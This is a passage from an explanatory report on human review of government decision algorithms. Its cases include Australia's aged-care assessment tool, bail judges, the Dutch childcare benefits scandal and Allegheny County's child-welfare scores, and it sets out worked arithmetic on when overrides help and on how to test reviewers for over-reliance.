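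The government prefers a narrower remedy. It expects to let assessors refer results to the department for review in exceptional circumstances from January 2027. Anderson doubts this will be enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. The government has also promised an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

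### When an override improves results

Everyone in this dispute has argued about an override without knowing how often the tool is wrong or how often assessors would be right to change its result. Both numbers matter, as a simpler yes-or-no decision shows.

Suppose a tool decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. Officials change 80 results. In 50 of these they repair an error, and in the other 30 they spoil a correct result. The number of correct decisions rises from 900 to 920, a net gain of 20. In general, if officials change n results and a share q of those changes repair an error, the net gain is

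n × (2q − 1)

Here q is 50/80, or 62.5%. Overrides improve accuracy only if q is above one half.

Officials improve on the tool's accuracy only if they overrule more wrong results than correct ones, which is hard because most of its results are correct. If they overruled 80 results at random, they would correct about 8 errors and spoil about 72 correct results. To correct as many errors as they introduce, they would have to choose cases in which the tool is wrong half the time, five times its usual rate.

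An override is a prediction that the tool has made a mistake, so its value depends on how often the tool makes mistakes. The officials in the example fix half of the tool's errors (50 of 100) and wrongly change about 3.3% of its correct results (30 of 900). Suppose a better tool gets 960 of 1,000 cases right and the officials' rates stay the same. They now fix 20 errors and spoil 32 correct results, leaving 12 fewer correct results than the tool alone would produce. Overrides by these officials do more harm than good once the tool's error rate falls below about 6%. An agency that improves its tool should therefore check again whether overrides still help.

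Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If wrongly refusing someone does three times as much harm as wrongly approving someone, overriding a refusal is worthwhile when the override is right more than 25% of the time, while overriding an approval is worthwhile only when it is right more than 75% of the time. This would justify letting officials raise an award more freely than they lower it, as long as the harm of a wrong approval includes the longer wait for others.

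With eight funding levels, an official can also be right that the tool made a mistake and still not improve the result. If a woman needs level 5 and the tool assigns level 4, an official who moves her to level 6 replaces one error with another of the same size. If six out of ten changes move people one level closer to what they need and the other four move people three levels further away, the ten changes do harm overall, even though most were improvements.

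Overrides are most useful for problems that nobody thought to put in a rule. Some other mistakes can be fixed by changing the rules. The Hindustan Times article suggests that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would. If so, the department should correct the formula, because leaving thousands of assessors to add a level case by case would help only the people whose assessors did so. In June 2026 the government gave people with motor neurone disease priority access under new rules, which helps all of them without anyone having to notice individual cases.

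### Bail judges who depart from an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial and could override it. They examined whether the overrides made decisions more accurate, meaning better at separating defendants who would commit misconduct if released from those who would not.

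As with welfare fraud, there is a selective labels problem, because nobody can see how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Angelova and her colleagues got around this by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Different judges therefore face similar defendants but release different shares of them, so researchers can use the more lenient judges' cases to estimate how defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. They could then compare each judge's decisions with what the algorithm would have achieved.

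When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of them chose no better than at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The evidence on why is only suggestive, but these judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to dramatic events.

An average would have hidden the minority of judges who used the override well. A court that looked only at that average might abolish the override and lose these judges' good decisions, or keep it and accept the other judges' mistakes. With enough cases per judge, the court could instead show each judge her own record, or let only the better ones overrule the algorithm freely.

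Assessors of older people may have more useful private information than these judges did. An assessor who has spent three hours with someone may have learned that the daughter who does the cooking is about to move away, the kind of fact that ends up in a free-text field. But we can't infer from the 90% figure how many assessors would use such facts well, because assessors do a different job with a different tool.

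The method doesn't work for care needs either. Officials can observe whether a released defendant turns up in court or commits a new offense, but no later event shows that a woman should have had level 5. If she goes into hospital after six months at level 4, she may have had too little help, or she may have fallen on a day when a carer was there. If she does well, that may be because her daughter canceled the move. The funding also affects what happens to her, so even a perfect record of her next year would not show how she would have fared at another level.

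The nearest substitute is the opinion of other clinicians. The department could draw a random sample of cases, including some where the assessor wanted to change the level and some where she didn't, and have several clinicians each set a level without seeing the tool's choice or the assessor's. Their average would be a rough standard for counting the errors that the assessor's changes would correct and the errors they would introduce. The clinicians would also disagree with one another, and where they disagreed widely, it would make little sense to call either the tool or the assessor wrong.

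### Four ways to handle disagreement

An agency can let officials change results freely, require written reasons, send each disagreement to a second official, or allow no changes. The table compares these designs on the 1,000 yes-or-no cases, using invented rates. Officials who must write reasons drop 5 of their 50 good changes and 12 of their 30 bad ones, and a second official approves 80% of the good changes and 30% of the bad ones. Other rates could change how the designs rank.

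| Design | Errors repaired | Correct results spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free override | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Override with reasons | 45 | 18 | 27 |
| Referral to a second official | 40 | 9 | 31 |
| Referral, but only for one disagreement in eight | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Letting officials overrule the result freely is quick and keeps the most information from the interview. It also brings back the differences between assessors that Australia was trying to remove, and it probably favors families who know how to argue.

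Writing a reason takes a few minutes and leaves a record that can be checked. If hundreds of assessors give the same reason for raising a level, the department has found a fault in the formula and can fix it for everyone. The software already asks for a reason when an assessor recommends a short-term program, so the change would need little new technology. The drawback is that disagreeing would take more work than agreeing, as it does with the Home Office's immigration tool.

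Referral does best in the table, but the table doesn't account for delay. An older person may wait weeks for a second official who has never met her and knows only what the assessor wrote down. The last row is closest to Australia's plan for January 2027, which has a route for exceptional circumstances. Officials can decide every case on such a route correctly and still fix few errors if few cases are accepted. Whether the plan works will depend on how the department defines "exceptional" and how many referrals it accepts.

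Having no override is the most consistent design in theory, but it gives assessors a reason to change their answers, since the answers are the only part they control. An assessor who is sure the tool has set the level too low could run it again after describing the person as slightly less able to wash or walk. This would hide her disagreement and corrupt the data the department uses to refine the algorithm. An open override would at least put the disagreement on record.

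Australia could combine these designs. An assessor might change a result by one level immediately, with written reasons, and send any larger change to a second official, who would have perhaps ten days to object before it took effect. That would limit both the delay and the damage one assessor could do. The department would also have to verify that all its assessors hold the clinical qualifications their jobs require, which Anderson found it had not done. It doesn't need a new law to check them.

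## How officials come to over-rely on a score

An official who can overrule a score may still accept a wrong one. *Over-reliance* means following a prediction even though other available evidence shows it is wrong. An official who follows a wrong score hasn't over-relied on it if everything else in the file supports it. Psychologists call over-reliance automation bias and distinguish two kinds of mistake. An official who investigates an honest claimant because the software flagged her makes an error of commission. One who overlooks an obviously false claim because the software didn't flag it makes an error of omission.

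### Why people follow a wrong score

People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to settle too close to it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Suppose a caseworker would put the chance of fraud at 20% after reading a file. If she sees a score of 70% first and then reads the file, she may settle on 45%. She feels that she has made up her own mind, but if her office investigates everything above 40%, the case is now investigated because she saw the score first. It is sensible to move somewhat toward a good score, because the score may reflect information she lacks. But if the software used the same records she is reading, she may take them as confirmation of the score and count the same evidence twice.

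Checking a score also takes time. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, a caseworker with 40 files and six hours can check at most 18 of them and has to decide the other 22 without one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper about advice from language models, summarizes research by Parasuraman and Manzey on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. They found that people were especially likely to skip an independent check when they had a lot else to think about.

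Fear of blame can make an official follow a score she doubts, because she can point to the score if the decision turns out to be wrong. If she overrules a score that was right, she can point only to her own judgment. Suppose she expects four times as much blame for overruling a right score as for following a wrong one. She will overrule the score only when she is more than 80% sure that it is wrong, even if the two mistakes do equal harm to the public. However, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites evidence that having to answer to others reduces automation bias. It probably matters whether officials have to answer for the quality of their decisions or only for departing from the score.

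A score without reasons is hard to check. If a caseworker knows that a claimant's score is high because two addresses don't match, she can ask about them. Without that reason, she has to search the whole file, and if she finds nothing, she can't tell whether the score is wrong or she missed something.

Reasons can also make bad advice more convincing. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that language models give advice with fluent explanations, which make it seem more credible. A bare score of 14 out of 20 at least looks crude, while a well-written memo recommending that an agency stop a benefit looks much the same whether its facts are right or wrong. The paper uses this argument to motivate having several AI agents audit such advice, but the argument does not establish how often working officials would accept a bad memo.

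Officials may also get out of practice at judging cases themselves. A caseworker who joins after the tool arrives may never learn to judge a file without it, and if the tool is good, she will rarely see it fail. If it is wrong in one case out of 50 and she handles ten cases a week, she will encounter an error about once every five weeks, and she may never find out that the tool was wrong.

The last mechanism is *selective adherence*, which means following a prediction more readily when it fits a stereotype or prior belief. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) describes Stevenson's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that judges were more likely to accept a low risk score for a white defendant and to overrule a similar score for a Black one. Selective adherence could therefore make decisions unfair even when the score is fair.

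### Ignoring good advice

The opposite fault is *algorithm aversion*, ignoring a tool's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. According to De-Arteaga and her colleagues, people often turn against a tool after seeing it make mistakes, and some still prefer human judgment even when they know the tool is more accurate. People are more willing to use a flawed tool if they have some control over it.

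Something similar may have happened more slowly in Kentucky's courts. After a 2011 reform made risk scores mandatory, judges released more defendants before trial, but most of that increase disappeared within a few years.

Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, such as reading a scan or finding a fault in a machine, where the truth already exists and a person could in principle discover it. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasting, such as predicting sales or reoffending, where even the best tool is often wrong. This pattern may partly reflect which tasks each group of researchers chose to study, but it might also suggest that fraud checks are more prone to automation bias and child protection to algorithm aversion.

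### Deciding which teacher to let go

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined they sat on the board of a high school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from the personnel office and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well she would perform. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, was never the one with the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which evidence to believe.

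The researchers told some participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had. People may give too much weight to any confident number from an expert, so the comparison tests whether they trust algorithms in particular. If they do, they should follow the algorithm's score more often than an identical one from consultants.

The table shows how many participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score despite her better written evaluation.

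| Experiment | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

About nine in ten participants didn't follow the score, and they didn't follow the algorithm significantly more often than they followed the consultants in any experiment. The civil servants followed it less often. They took part only weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and not statistically significant. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore attribute most of the civil servants' distrust to the scandal.

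In the second and third experiments, the teacher with the lowest score had either a typical Dutch surname or the Moroccan surname El Amrani. Among the 792 citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when she was called El Amrani, compared with 8.6% when her name was Dutch. This is weak evidence of selective adherence, because the difference is statistically significant in a test that looks only for a difference in the expected direction (p = 0.042) but not in the usual test, which allows for either direction (p = 0.083).

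Most of the gap also came from participants who thought the scores came from consultants. They dismissed 12.9% of teachers called El Amrani and 6.2% of those with a Dutch name. Participants given the algorithm's scores dismissed 11.6% and 10.6%, respectively. The difference between these two gaps could be due to chance, but the experiment offers little evidence of selective adherence to algorithms as such.

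The civil servants did the reverse. The 1,203 of Dutch descent dismissed the teacher in 5.0% of cases when she was called El Amrani and in 8.3% when she had a Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. They also acknowledge that the civil servants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced in a survey from a panel linked to the government.

These experiments leave out most of the causes of over-reliance. Participants made one decision, with no queue of other cases, no supervisor and no years of getting used to the tool. The researchers had told them the scores were 95% accurate, so following a score was not obviously a mistake. The experiments show that people are not more likely to follow a number just because it is attributed to an algorithm, but the results are much weaker evidence of how a tired caseworker would treat software that has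 been right in the last 500 cases.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of registered daycare for parents who work or study. In 2013 the tax authority adopted a model to identify the applications most likely to be inaccurate, according to EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a self-learning system that gave applications a risk score. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that people without Dutch citizenship received higher scores as a result.

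The model also learned from experience, which Amnesty argues created a loop in which it flagged non-Dutch applicants more and more often. Selective labels could produce such a loop if officials checked foreigners' files more closely.

A civil servant had to review each flagged application by hand and could ask the family for more information. But according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), reviewers received no information about why the system had given an application a high score. They therefore couldn't see when citizenship had raised a score, for example because the mother was Moroccan, and so couldn't discount it. Knowing only that the score was high gave them a reason to keep searching for a mistake.

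Selection could have severe consequences. The tax authority suspended families' benefits, could impose heavy fines, and demanded that some families repay tens of thousands of euros. Some went bankrupt, and others suffered mental illness or divorced. Many of those affected were of Moroccan, Turkish or Dutch Antillean origin. A parliamentary report in December 2020 called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month.

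Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat the scandal as an example of selective adherence, in which officials failed to question scores that fitted their prejudices. This is plausible, and the Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. But the authority would have found the same if officials had discriminated regardless of the score. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing how reviewers treated Dutch and foreign applicants with the same score. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

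A court case in The Hague illustrates the harm to one family. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that the tax authority reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from a mother of three over eight benefit years, although some of the demands were justified. The authority also took money from her housing and healthcare benefits and, from 2017 to 2022, seized part of her wages, leaving her €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. She said she lost her home twice.

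The state eventually paid her €197,092, which she said all went to debts. Her children received a total of €22,000 from a scheme that pays fixed amounts by age. On November 25, 2026, the court held that the state was also liable for the children's own losses, because it had not considered their interests enough. The court called the family's case exceptional, so other children can't simply rely on the ruling.

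### Compensating the families

About 69,000 people had applied for compensation by the end of 2023, and the government has recognized more than 43,000 of them as victims. Each gets back the money the tax authority wrongly collected, plus at least €30,000. By February 2026 all of them had received an individual assessment, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), though about 7,400 were contesting theirs. Payments after this assessment averaged more than €40,000.

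Parents who lost more than this, such as a home or a job, can claim further damages. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) says about 19,000 had done so by March 2026, of whom 3,300 had received compensation. About 9,000 others were waiting for a committee that calculates each person's actual losses. At its existing pace, the committee would have needed 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to switch to one of two faster routes that use standard amounts.

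The faster routes have problems too. The progress report to parliament, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (1848.nl, 2026), reports that the government's own route, MijnHerstel, has gained momentum. But the other route, run by a foundation, settles only about 300 claims a month. It would have to handle at least 675 a month for everyone entitled to extra compensation to get an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

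The courts disagree about whether to fine the benefits agency for delays. On June 3, 2026, the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such cases, found that decisions on actual losses had completely stalled. It stopped imposing financial penalties for delay because they weren't producing faster decisions. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that a lower court openly refused to follow this ruling because parents cannot enforce a judgment without penalties. The lower court gives the agency 66 weeks beyond the legal limit of 52, then charges €50 a day up to €15,000.

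Enneking (2026) reports in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* that the Dutch government sent parliament a bill in October to set clearer steps and deadlines for the help parents get from their local councils. The bill would also give parents living abroad support on the same terms as those in the Netherlands.

### What a low override rate can mean

For several years Poland used a computer profile to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. Officials could change the result in both systems but seldom did, which may mean that they over-relied on it.

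Officials who rarely override a score may be relying on it too much, but a low override rate alone can't show this. If two offices each decide 1,000 cases and officials in each correct 30 wrong results, both have an override rate of 3%, even though one office may have missed many more errors than the other.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the tool | 30 | 200 |
| Results that officials change | 30 | 30 |
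| Wrong results that remain | 0 | 170 |

Officials in both offices override the score 3% of the time. In the first office they catch every mistake, while in the second they let 85% of the mistakes through.

A low override rate can have other explanations, some innocent and some less so. Officials may adjust their answers to get the result they want, as Australia's care assessors could, and counting overrides wouldn't detect this. Or the rules may make overriding so much trouble that officials accept results they know are wrong. More training in spotting the tool's mistakes wouldn't fix this.

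A low override rate becomes informative once someone has measured how often the tool is wrong. If an independent review finds errors in 10% of results and officials change only 1%, at least nine out of ten errors go uncorrected. A better test is to compare how often officials follow the tool when it is right and when it is wrong. Agencies can rarely do this because they don't usually know which results were wrong. A software fault in Pennsylvania made such a comparison possible.

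### Allegheny County's miscalculated scores

Since August 2016, workers on the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a family. The score uses county records to predict whether a child will go into foster care or become the subject of another report. When the foster care score is 18 or more, the software labels the investigation "mandatory", although a worker can still decide against it if a supervisor agrees.

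For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software showed workers incorrect scores. After the county disclosed the fault, De-Arteaga and her colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers had done in 11,802 referrals.

Workers responded to the tool by investigating more of the highest-risk cases. That share rose from 58% to 71%, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they didn't follow the tool blindly. They investigated 66% of all cases it labeled mandatory, and 57% of those it labeled mandatory by mistake.

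The gap between 66% and 57% is modest, but the 57% may overstate how often officials investigated because of a false label. The errors were often small, so many wrongly labeled families may still have been at fairly high risk, and what the caller had said probably justified investigating some of them.

Workers were much better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The results of the visits supported these decisions, as social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. Workers did not clearly correct for scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. This difference would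 fit a fear of blame, since a worker risks more by ignoring a high score than by investigating a family with a low one.

De-Arteaga and her colleagues suggest several reasons why workers caught so many errors. Workers could still hear what the caller said and look up the county's records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so workers hired since might catch fewer errors. And the tool gave no reasons for its scores. If it had listed the facts it used, workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped looking at the records.

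#### Racial gaps in investigations

A second study, by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, examined racial disparities by comparing the workers' decisions in Allegheny County with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child whose score was high. After the county sent them corrected data, they repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

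| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The racial gap in the workers' decisions was less than half the size of the tool's, but almost the same as before the tool was introduced. The study therefore shows that workers resisted a disparity in the scores, not that they reduced their own. The simulated policy would also lead to investigations of many more children of both races than the workers' decisions did. A fairer comparison would raise the tool's threshold until the number of children investigated was the same, and the gap might then be larger or smaller.

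The corrected data did reverse another finding. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the workers using it (51.0% against 46.5%), but in the new one it was slightly less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion from either comparison. They also note that accuracy here means predicting foster care placement, while workers were trying to decide something else, such as whether a child was safe that day.

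### What social workers say and what they do

For *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), Thea Snow interviewed 13 people who work in children's services in the United States and Britain about three such tools. Nine combined the tool's advice with their own judgment, five ignored it, and only one deferred to it (some did more than one of these). Those who ignored the tool tended to understand it poorly and to think that human judgment was better. One had visited a school about a child whom the tool had flagged as high risk and learned that the child had died.

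This is weak evidence that deference is rare. Practitioners at two of the four sites were not yet using the tool in their everyday work, so they were predicting their own behavior. At least one had been told in training not to base decisions on the tool alone and so knew what answer was expected.

The person who deferred shows why self-reports are unreliable. She said that even five warning flags wouldn't guide her decision. Snow then described a child with five flags whom the practitioner had met and found no reason to worry about, and she answered that she would investigate at once. Snow points out that she may have been cautious rather than deferential, because a social worker who ignores five flags takes a serious risk. A clearer sign of deference would be deciding not to investigate because of a low score, despite one's own concerns, and nobody in the interviews did that.

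Combining the tool with one's own judgment doesn't remove bias either. Seven of the nine people who did this showed signs of bias. Some said they would treat a low-risk child more cautiously because a similar case had gone wrong the week before.

### A trial with child protection teams

The best evidence on working officials comes from a randomized trial in another American county (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). Teams of about five social workers meet there every weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random share of the trial's 4,681 cases, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would go into foster care within two years. Teams didn't have to use the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of those cases.

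Children in the group with the tool later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the group without it. Because the researchers used hospital records, their measure of success didn't depend on the judgment of the agency that made the decisions. The teams investigated about as many families as before but chose different ones.

Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation and on what had changed at home. They may also have asked whether another investigation would help, which is a different question from how much danger the child was in. The notes can't prove this explanation, but the result shows that officials can benefit from a score without following it.

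The tool also seems to have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black children. Without it, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children, even at similar levels of risk. With it, they investigated Black children with low scores about as often as other children with low scores. This finding is tentative because only 4% of the children in the trial were Black.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They had to simulate that comparison because leaving the decision to the software was neither legal nor practical. They think it helped that workers had information the software lacked and discussed each case as a group. A benefits officer working alone, with nine minutes for each file and no more information than the software has, would have neither advantage.

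## Designing and testing human review

Laws that require human oversight of algorithms usually do not guarantee reviewers the extra information or group discussion that seems to have helped those child protection teams. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and papers about particular tools.

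Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Another 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and ten of those concern American risk tools for criminal justice or child welfare. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but they suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

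Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every result without reading it. Officials with real discretion often misjudge the algorithm. For example, London police who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct about three times as often as they were. Training reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. Catching an algorithm's mistakes is also hard because agencies usually adopt algorithms that predict better than the staff who review them.

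Oversight rules can also shift blame from leaders to staff. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the department's leaders had chosen to use a system that nearly always needed correcting.

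Green would require agencies to show in writing, before using an algorithm, that it is reliable and suited to the decision. If people were to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need experiments showing that they could do so. Ideally, it would test laypeople first and then its own staff. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by police.

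Green's evidence shows that human review often fails, but not that it has to. He leaves open whether better design would help, and the later child protection trial suggests that the benefit can be large. Johann Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that reviewers will sometimes be careless or biased, an approach he calls institutionalised distrust. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, the data protection authority for EU institutions, lists Laux's safeguards, which include rotating the overseers, having several people decide and publishing tests of how well they do. This is compatible with most of Green's proposal, since he also wants tests. But Green is right that even perfect reviewers can't justify an algorithm that an agency shouldn't be using.

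### What a reviewer needs

A caseworker who writes down her own judgment before she sees the score is less likely to give the score too much weight. Green cites experiments, some of them his own, in which this step improved people's use of an algorithm. The record also shows when reviewers changed their minds after seeing the score. If they did so in 150 of 1,000 cases, the agency could check whether those changes were improvements. However, someone must read every file properly before seeing the score, and an overloaded reviewer may just enter a guess.

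The evidence on showing reasons with the score is less encouraging. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. The clinicians chose significantly worse treatments when the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation. EDPS also cites research suggesting that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get the answer right. Agencies should probably favor reasons a reviewer can check, such as "the claimant's payslip and tax record differ by £300", over a general account of why the claim looks risky.

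A reviewer also needs information the model lacks. If her screen shows only the records the software used, she may spot a data fault but can add little else. The Dutch data protection authority's guidance of July 2025 requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In a benefits office, that could mean phoning the claimant before deciding. Reviewers may still give the extra information too little weight. In experiments that Green cites, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to put more weight on risk and less on other considerations.

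Reviewers need time to examine each case. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during reviews. An agency could set the maximum by timing careful reviews. If its staff can review 120 cases a day at that pace and the model flags 200, the agency should raise the threshold for flagging cases or hire more reviewers.

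An official may also have the power to override a score but be afraid to use it. EDPS reports that in Poland, where advisers could change the computer's profile of an unemployed person, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. EDPS's checklist therefore recommends putting the power to override in the job description and letting reviewers halt the whole system without reprisal if they suspect a wider fault. An agency could also require reviewers to write a sentence explaining their decision whether they agree or disagree with the score, so that neither choice takes more work.

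Even reviewers who are shielded from punishment may fail to protect the public. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions, giving them advice from either an AI system designed to reduce bias or one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A benefits officer whose managers care mainly about savings might likewise put savings ahead of fairness.

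A second reader can catch mistakes that the first one misses. Suppose each reader catches 60% of wrongful refusals. If they work independently and either can stop a refusal, together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). But if the second reader sees the same misleading score and knows what the first decided, she may miss nearly all the same mistakes. EDPS therefore calls for independent checks of high-impact decisions, with a set procedure for resolving disagreements. Second readers also make extra work by objecting to correct refusals. If two independent readers each wrongly object to 10% of them, at least one will object to 19%. An agency could limit this work by using second readers only for decisions that harm someone, such as stopping a benefit.

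### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An agency can measure over-reliance by giving staff past cases in which it has deliberately made some scores wrong. Suppose it chooses 200 cases and plants a wrong score in 40 of them. Reviewers decide 30 of those 40 cases correctly when they can't see the scores, but only 18 when they can. The difference of 12 cases measures their over-reliance on the scores.

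To make the comparison fair, the agency should randomly divide its reviewers into two groups and have each group review all 200 cases. The first group sees scores only for cases 1 to 100, and the second only for cases 101 to 200, with 20 planted errors in each half. Two people then review each case, one with its score and one without. If each group divides both halves evenly among its members, every reviewer also works both with and without scores.

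The test cases need reliable answers, preferably from thorough checks of a random sample rather than from appeals. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, because staff would easily catch a low risk score on a file full of forged payslips. The agency should make half of the wrong scores too high and half too low. Workers in Allegheny County noticed wrongly low scores much more readily than wrongly high ones, and a test with errors in only one direction would not have shown this difference.

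The other 160 cases show whether the correct scores help. The figures in the second row are invented:

| Cases | Right decisions without the score | Right decisions with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 with a wrong score | 30 | 18 |
| 160 with a correct score | 128 | 148 |
| All 200 | 158 | 166 |

These reviewers over-rely on the score but still make more correct decisions with it than without it. Whether that holds in daily work depends on how often the real tool is wrong. If reviewers keep performing at the rates in the table, seeing the score helps them as long as it is wrong in fewer than about 29% of cases. Below about 14%, however, they would be right more often if they always followed the score, because they reject too many correct ones. The agency might still keep the reviewers to prevent wrongful refusals, but it should then count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately.

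#### Chance

The drop of 12 in errors caught could partly be luck. If the results are independent of one another, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 4 to 20 errors, so the reviewers almost certainly over-rely on the score, but the agency can't say precisely how much. If they had caught 26 errors with the score instead of 18, the drop would be 4 and the interval would run from −4 to 12, which is compatible with no over-reliance. The agency would need about 160 planted errors to distinguish a drop of that proportion from chance.

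One reviewer can also distort the result. If four reviewers share the work, each sees the score in ten of the planted cases. A reviewer who copied every score would miss all ten errors, though she would probably have caught seven or eight without the scores. She alone could account for more than half the drop, so the agency should talk to her before it redesigns the process for everyone. With so few reviewers, the interval also understates the uncertainty.

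#### Staff who know they are being tested

Reviewers usually check more carefully when they know they are being tested. They also learn to distrust the scores when one in five is wrong, which they might not do if the real tool were wrong in one case out of 50. The test therefore probably understates how much they over-rely on the tool. A large drop in their accuracy when the scores are wrong is still a clear warning, but a small drop is only weak evidence that they will catch the real tool's errors.

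X-ray security screening offers a way around this. EDPS describes software that adds images of fictional threats to the screen at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A benefits office could put a few closed cases, with invented names, into its ordinary queue. It would tell staff about the practice but not which cases were planted, and would make sure that those cases triggered no letters and stopped no payments. If 20 reviewers each received two planted errors a month, the office would have 40 results a month under normal working conditions. It would still need to hide some scores to get a comparison.

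EDPS recommends regular exercises of this kind, as long as they harm neither the reviewers' performance nor members of the public. It also recommends periodically testing how staff decide without the system. An agency should use the results to improve the process and the training. If it punishes reviewers for missing planted errors, they may protect themselves by rejecting more scores, including correct ones, so the agency should also track how often reviewers reject scores that are correct.

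#### Cases with no agreed answer

Some questions, such as whether a worrying report about a family justifies a visit, have no agreed right answer. As with levels of home care, a panel of experienced colleagues could judge each file without seeing the score. The agency would then count errors only in files on which, say, four out of five panel members agree.

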